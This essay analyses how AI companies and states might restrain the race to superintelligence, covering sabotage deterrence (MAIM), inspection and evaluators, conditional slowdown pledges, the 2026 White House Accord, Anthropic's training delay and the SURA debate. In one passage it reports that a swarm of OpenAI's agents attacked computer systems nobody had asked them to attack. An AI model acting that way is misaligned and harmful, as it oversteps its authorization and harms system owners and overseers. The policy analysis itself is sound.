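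A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Companies can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run AI agents that do research. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would need access to records of what the chips ran, which could expose trade secrets.

People inside a company can see more than outsiders can. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the detection lag by hosting "embedded evaluators" such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If evaluators reported on a firm's undeployed models, its rival would learn of a breach early and could start racing at once, so the firm would gain less by breaching in secret.

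Delays in publishing the evaluators' findings would add to the detection lag, so rivals might need a way to receive urgent warnings before a full report. Evaluators may also see only what the company chooses to show them. An evaluator in San Francisco can't tell the American government what a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou is doing.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

A government that detects a dangerous project abroad still needs a response that works before the project succeeds. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

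*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a series of escalating attacks. A state could begin with cyberattacks, go on to corrupt a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroy data centres or the supply chains for chips. The threat alone might deter states from provocative projects. The MAIM proposal also includes inspection, talks about where the limits lie, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

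A threat to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because stopping the bid protects the state that acts, while retaliating after a nuclear attack gains it nothing.

However, the threat of stopping a project may not be enough to deter a state from starting it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose restraint is worth 3 per period, and a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of winning 10 but otherwise ends in sabotage that leaves the state with 3. The attempt is then worth 3.7 on average, which is more than restraint. If sabotage leaves the state with only 2, the attempt is worth 2.8 and the threat deters it. A deterrent therefore has to take more from the state than the project itself.

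Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, which would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose less risky methods. That would slow the rival down, but it is a weaker result than deterrence.

### Where the threat could fail

Detection is the hardest part, because a country that buys large numbers of chips might be preparing a bid for dominance or a national cloud service. Suppose one in twenty suspicious projects is a real bid, and intelligence agencies correctly identify nine in ten real bids and nine in ten harmless projects. About two thirds of their alarms would still be false, because harmless projects are far more common. Acting on every alarm would lead to many needless attacks, but waiting for certainty could take too long.

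AI Frontiers also warns that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. That is true, but a threat of sabotage gives states another reason to hide their work.

Critics also doubt that states could agree on what would justify an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. They add that a red line need not be precise to work. The United States has hinted that it might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit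 lies.

A cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity is obvious to everyone. But AI systems are gradually taking over more of the work in AI research, and an outsider may not notice when people stop making the important decisions.

The time available is also uncertain. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the timeline at months to years, and that inspection would let states set earlier red lines if necessary. An earlier red line would allow more time to respond but would also forbid more harmless work.

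The threat could start a war. Arnold describes a spiral, like that of the homeowner and the burglar, in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to success, and so attacks first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They argue that states would turn to sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make it less chaotic. Their argument is a good reason to discuss limits in advance, but it doesn't show that states would stop at the lower rungs of the ladder.

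### Building the threat into an agreement

A later proposal combines sabotage with inspection. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls a joint system of AI regulation its linchpin. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the other countries were doing.

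If the agreement broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it. According to the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, each side might hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. The countries could also build new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Like Schelling's exchange of hostages, this would leave each side's investment exposed to the other. It would also make the growth of AI reversible, so neither side could keep a lead it had built under the agreement.

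A hidden project could still defeat the plan. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that one would both escape detection and progress fast enough at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. But whether a hidden project is worth trying depends on the prize. With the construction firms' payoffs, a 10 per cent chance is worth taking if winning brings more than about 21 per period, and here the winner would dominate every rival. One reader also objected that China could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States.

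Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that they estimate about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman mainly criticises the scenario for assuming the political change it would need. Better inspection can show each government whether the other is cheating, but both must first want an agreement enough to let the inspectors in.

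## Promises to slow down if others do

A company or government that wants a slower race, but fears that rivals would take advantage, can promise to slow down if its rivals also slow down. Inspectors can help show whether the others have kept such a promise, but somebody first has to decide when the promise takes effect. Leaders of the main AI companies discussed conditional slowdowns throughout 2026, and by the end of the year outsiders could compare what they had said with what they had done.

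### How a conditional promise works

Suppose two firms each promise to slow down as soon as the other does. Both keep their word if they slow down together, but they also keep it if they race forever, because each is still waiting for the other to slow down. To start slowing down, they need either an event that commits both at the same moment or a firm willing to go first.

Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, all frontier developers would pause certain kinds of research whenever one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They would resume after analysing the capabilities and taking adequate precautions. The weak point is the developer that makes the discovery, because reporting it would halt that developer's own work. The developer therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to decide that the capabilities are not quite dangerous enough to require a pause.

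A firm may lose little by going first if nobody can win outright. Suppose both construction firms are undercutting each other and earning 1 per period. One bids high for a single period, which earns it nothing, and goes back to undercutting if its rival doesn't follow. If the rival follows, both earn 3 per period from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile if the rival is at least 6 per cent likely to follow.

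The attempt becomes riskier if the rival might use that period to win outright and leave the first firm with nothing. The table assumes that nobody can win outright at any other time, and that restraint lasts once both firms begin it.

| Chance of losing everything while going first | Chance of the rival following needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 29% |

A short pause keeps the first figure low. But it also gives rivals less time to notice the pause, believe in it and respond.

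### Promises that lapse when a rival takes risks

Some companies have made the opposite kind of conditional promise, to restrain themselves unless a rival's conduct gives them reason to stop. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

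Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause in 2025. The February 2026 version dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models whenever the company's safeguards were not ready. Instead, the company committed to a delay only if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, so it would not have to delay if it thought it was second.

Under both policies, the company that made the promise also judges whether the conditions hold. Anyone can see that a rival has released a model, but whether its safeguards are "comparable" is a matter of opinion. The restraint may also not last long, because any one rival can trigger the clause. If each of five rivals independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a risky system in a given year, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

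Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards after a rival has done so protect a careful company from losing ground to a careless one, but they are a poor deterrent. Lowering safeguards in response does little harm to that rival and mostly adds to the danger for everyone else.

### What AI leaders offered in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. That condition was so hard to meet that he risked very little by making the offer. Amodei said that foreign competition was the main obstacle, and that he and Hassabis could work something out if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China.

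In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It urged Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing it so that safety work can keep up. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, had called the ability to do this "capability restraint".

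The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they promised nothing about their own work. But the statement let each of them see how many people at rival companies shared the worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

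Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more specific proposal in September. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The plan had three steps:

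1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step, hosting evaluators, was the only one Anthropic committed to regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but hosting them doesn't slow it down. The limits on speed came from the other two steps, which depended on other companies and on governments.

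Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed a slowdown, and Martin notes that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too. That is the year's clearest example of a company promising to match a rival's move. OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public while it continued its safety work. The delay may have been costly, but it did not commit OpenAI to training models more slowly.

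David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. That was a reasonable challenge to a single company, since any one of them could have slowed down alone, and Altman said that OpenAI did not need new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But antitrust law makes it harder for several companies to agree on a joint limit, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

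### The limit set by China

Amodei wanted to gain time without giving up the United States' lead in AI. This limits how much time American companies can gain on their own. Suppose they are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese companies keep their current pace. The lead then lasts 18 months, during which the American companies make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but would gain the same nine months.

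If the overall lead is close to the six to twelve months that Amodei estimated for cyber capabilities in May, slowing down at home would give him at most about one year, the low end of the year or two he hoped for. The limit could be higher, because followers who learn partly by copying the leader would slow down too. Export controls could also lengthen the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

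Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary.

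Amodei ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison holds only if neither side could use a small hidden lead to disarm the other.

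### The Accord and the hotline

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that it has four layers of controls and audits.

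The "morally binding" accord created no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. The commitments concern how companies supervise their models rather than how fast they build them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, show optimism and self-police.

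The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which is a danger if both are nervous. But reporting an accident is much less demanding than accepting a limit on the pace of AI development, because neither government has to slow down to do it.

### What Anthropic did next

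On 5 November, METR published an analysis estimating that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers thought that much of the speedup came from using AI to help with the work.

The finding is awkward for Amodei, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because the company had not promised to slow down. It also doesn't show that Anthropic sped up after the September essay. METR compared the pace with a year earlier, and about four of its 11 weeks of data, which ran from mid-August to late October, came before the essay. Outsiders learned of the acceleration only because Anthropic let METR see its internal data and interview its staff.

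At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei also announced voluntary steps, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future ones more capable.

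Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A model typically spends seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could lose the lead by waiting six. But Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

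The waiting period may matter more, because it interrupts the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's very uncertain median estimates of how long each wait would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
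| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The first row assumes that Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the period of rapid progress. The second assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

The next table sets out what each promise committed people to.

| Promise | Does it limit speed? | Does it depend on rivals? | What enforces it? |
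|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis at Davos | Yes | Yes, on all of them | Nothing |
| July statement | No | No | Nothing to enforce |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | No | No | Publicity |
| White House Accord | No | No | Publicity, unless it becomes law |
| Anthropic's training delay | Slightly | No | Publicity |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Slightly | No | Publicity |

The promise that would have slowed development most came with a condition that nobody expected to be met. The steps Anthropic actually took were small and did not depend on what its rivals did, so they gave those rivals no particular reason to respond.

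Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practice anyway. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in them. This "race to the top" can plausibly spread measures that require little sacrifice, such as hosting evaluators. It seems less likely to spread slower training, because a company that doesn't slow down gains ground on those that do. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's own progress encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

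In the November essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Only Anthropic can judge whether it believes that, so a rival could hardly rely on the promise.

### Should one company stop alone?

The writer Scott Alexander started a dispute in the autumn with an essay called *Against SURA*, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He uses the term for the view that companies worried about AI should stop building it even if they expect others to continue, and that worried employees should resign. He objects that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

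Alexander does not oppose pauses in general. In the earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause defends one in which the United States and China both slow the training of new models while people keep using existing ones. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety.

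*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument from a critic's point of view. Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on a fallback he calls Plan C. Under this plan, careful companies build powerful AI with as long a lead as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. He objects that if the careful companies have already stopped and their worried staff have resigned, nobody is left to carry it out.

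Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that monitoring and delays are costly, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and closer competition would push everyone towards riskier choices.

Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops capabilities research and moves the staff to safety work and products, so it keeps its people and its income. If its pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training. A company acting alone can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one definition with all its rivals. It can then tighten the definition as others join.

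An invented example shows how much this changes. Suppose a careful company would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it built superintelligence first, and a careless one would have a 30 per cent chance. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 20 per cent. Suppose also that a global pause would reduce that risk to 5 per cent.

If the careful company stops for good and nobody follows, the risk rises to 30 per cent, so stopping is worthwhile only if it has at least a 40 per cent chance of bringing about a global pause. If the company stops temporarily and resumes with a 40 per cent chance of being first, a failed attempt raises the risk only to 22 per cent, so a 12 per cent chance of success is enough to justify trying. Alexander's argument is strong against a permanent stop but much weaker against a temporary one.

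Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier to obtain than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals have really slowed down, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about how they will react. Companies seldom act on evidence like that. An executive can order a pause without settling either question.

The same difficulty returns at the end of the pause, when the company must decide whether its rivals have paused too. A fixed end date would help, with training resuming then unless rivals have given clear proof of their own pause, such as access for inspectors. Lifland supports a similar sequence for countries. The United States would pause to show China that it is serious, try very hard to negotiate, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China insists on racing.

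Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to the fallback itself, which rests on the belief that AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys must therefore go faster. Rivals with openly domineering aims can reason the same way. This is a serious problem for conditional promises, because a company that considers itself the safest has an excuse to keep going whatever its rivals offer. Some companies may really be more careful than others, as Alexander could reply, but rivals can't easily tell which ones, and every company has an interest in claiming to be one of them.

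### How the promises compare with the four conditions

Of the four conditions that reciprocity needs, the promises of 2026 met some among American companies and fewer between the United States and China.

| Condition | Leading American companies | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| They expect to meet again | Yes | Yes, unless one gains lasting dominance |
| The victim can see a breach | Partly, where evaluators have access | Hardly |
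| The victim can still retaliate | Yes, by speeding up again | Yes, for now |
| Retaliation costs more than a breach gains | Not shown | Not shown |

Even good access for evaluators would not fully meet the second condition, because the companies never agreed on a limit to their pace. METR could report that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed, but nobody could say whether that was too fast.

The fourth condition is the furthest from being met. Retaliation takes away the benefits of mutual restraint, and the companies had not yet created many such benefits. For example, a rival that ignored Anthropic's waiting period would face no response, because the wait did not depend on what others did.

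Anthropic could offer to extend its wait from 14 days to 28 if its main rivals adopted a 14-day wait, and to return to 14 if they dropped it. Each company would then have something to lose by breaking its commitment, and Anthropic would risk only two extra weeks at a time. Evaluators would have to confirm that each company kept to its wait, since a company could easily use a new model for research without telling anyone.
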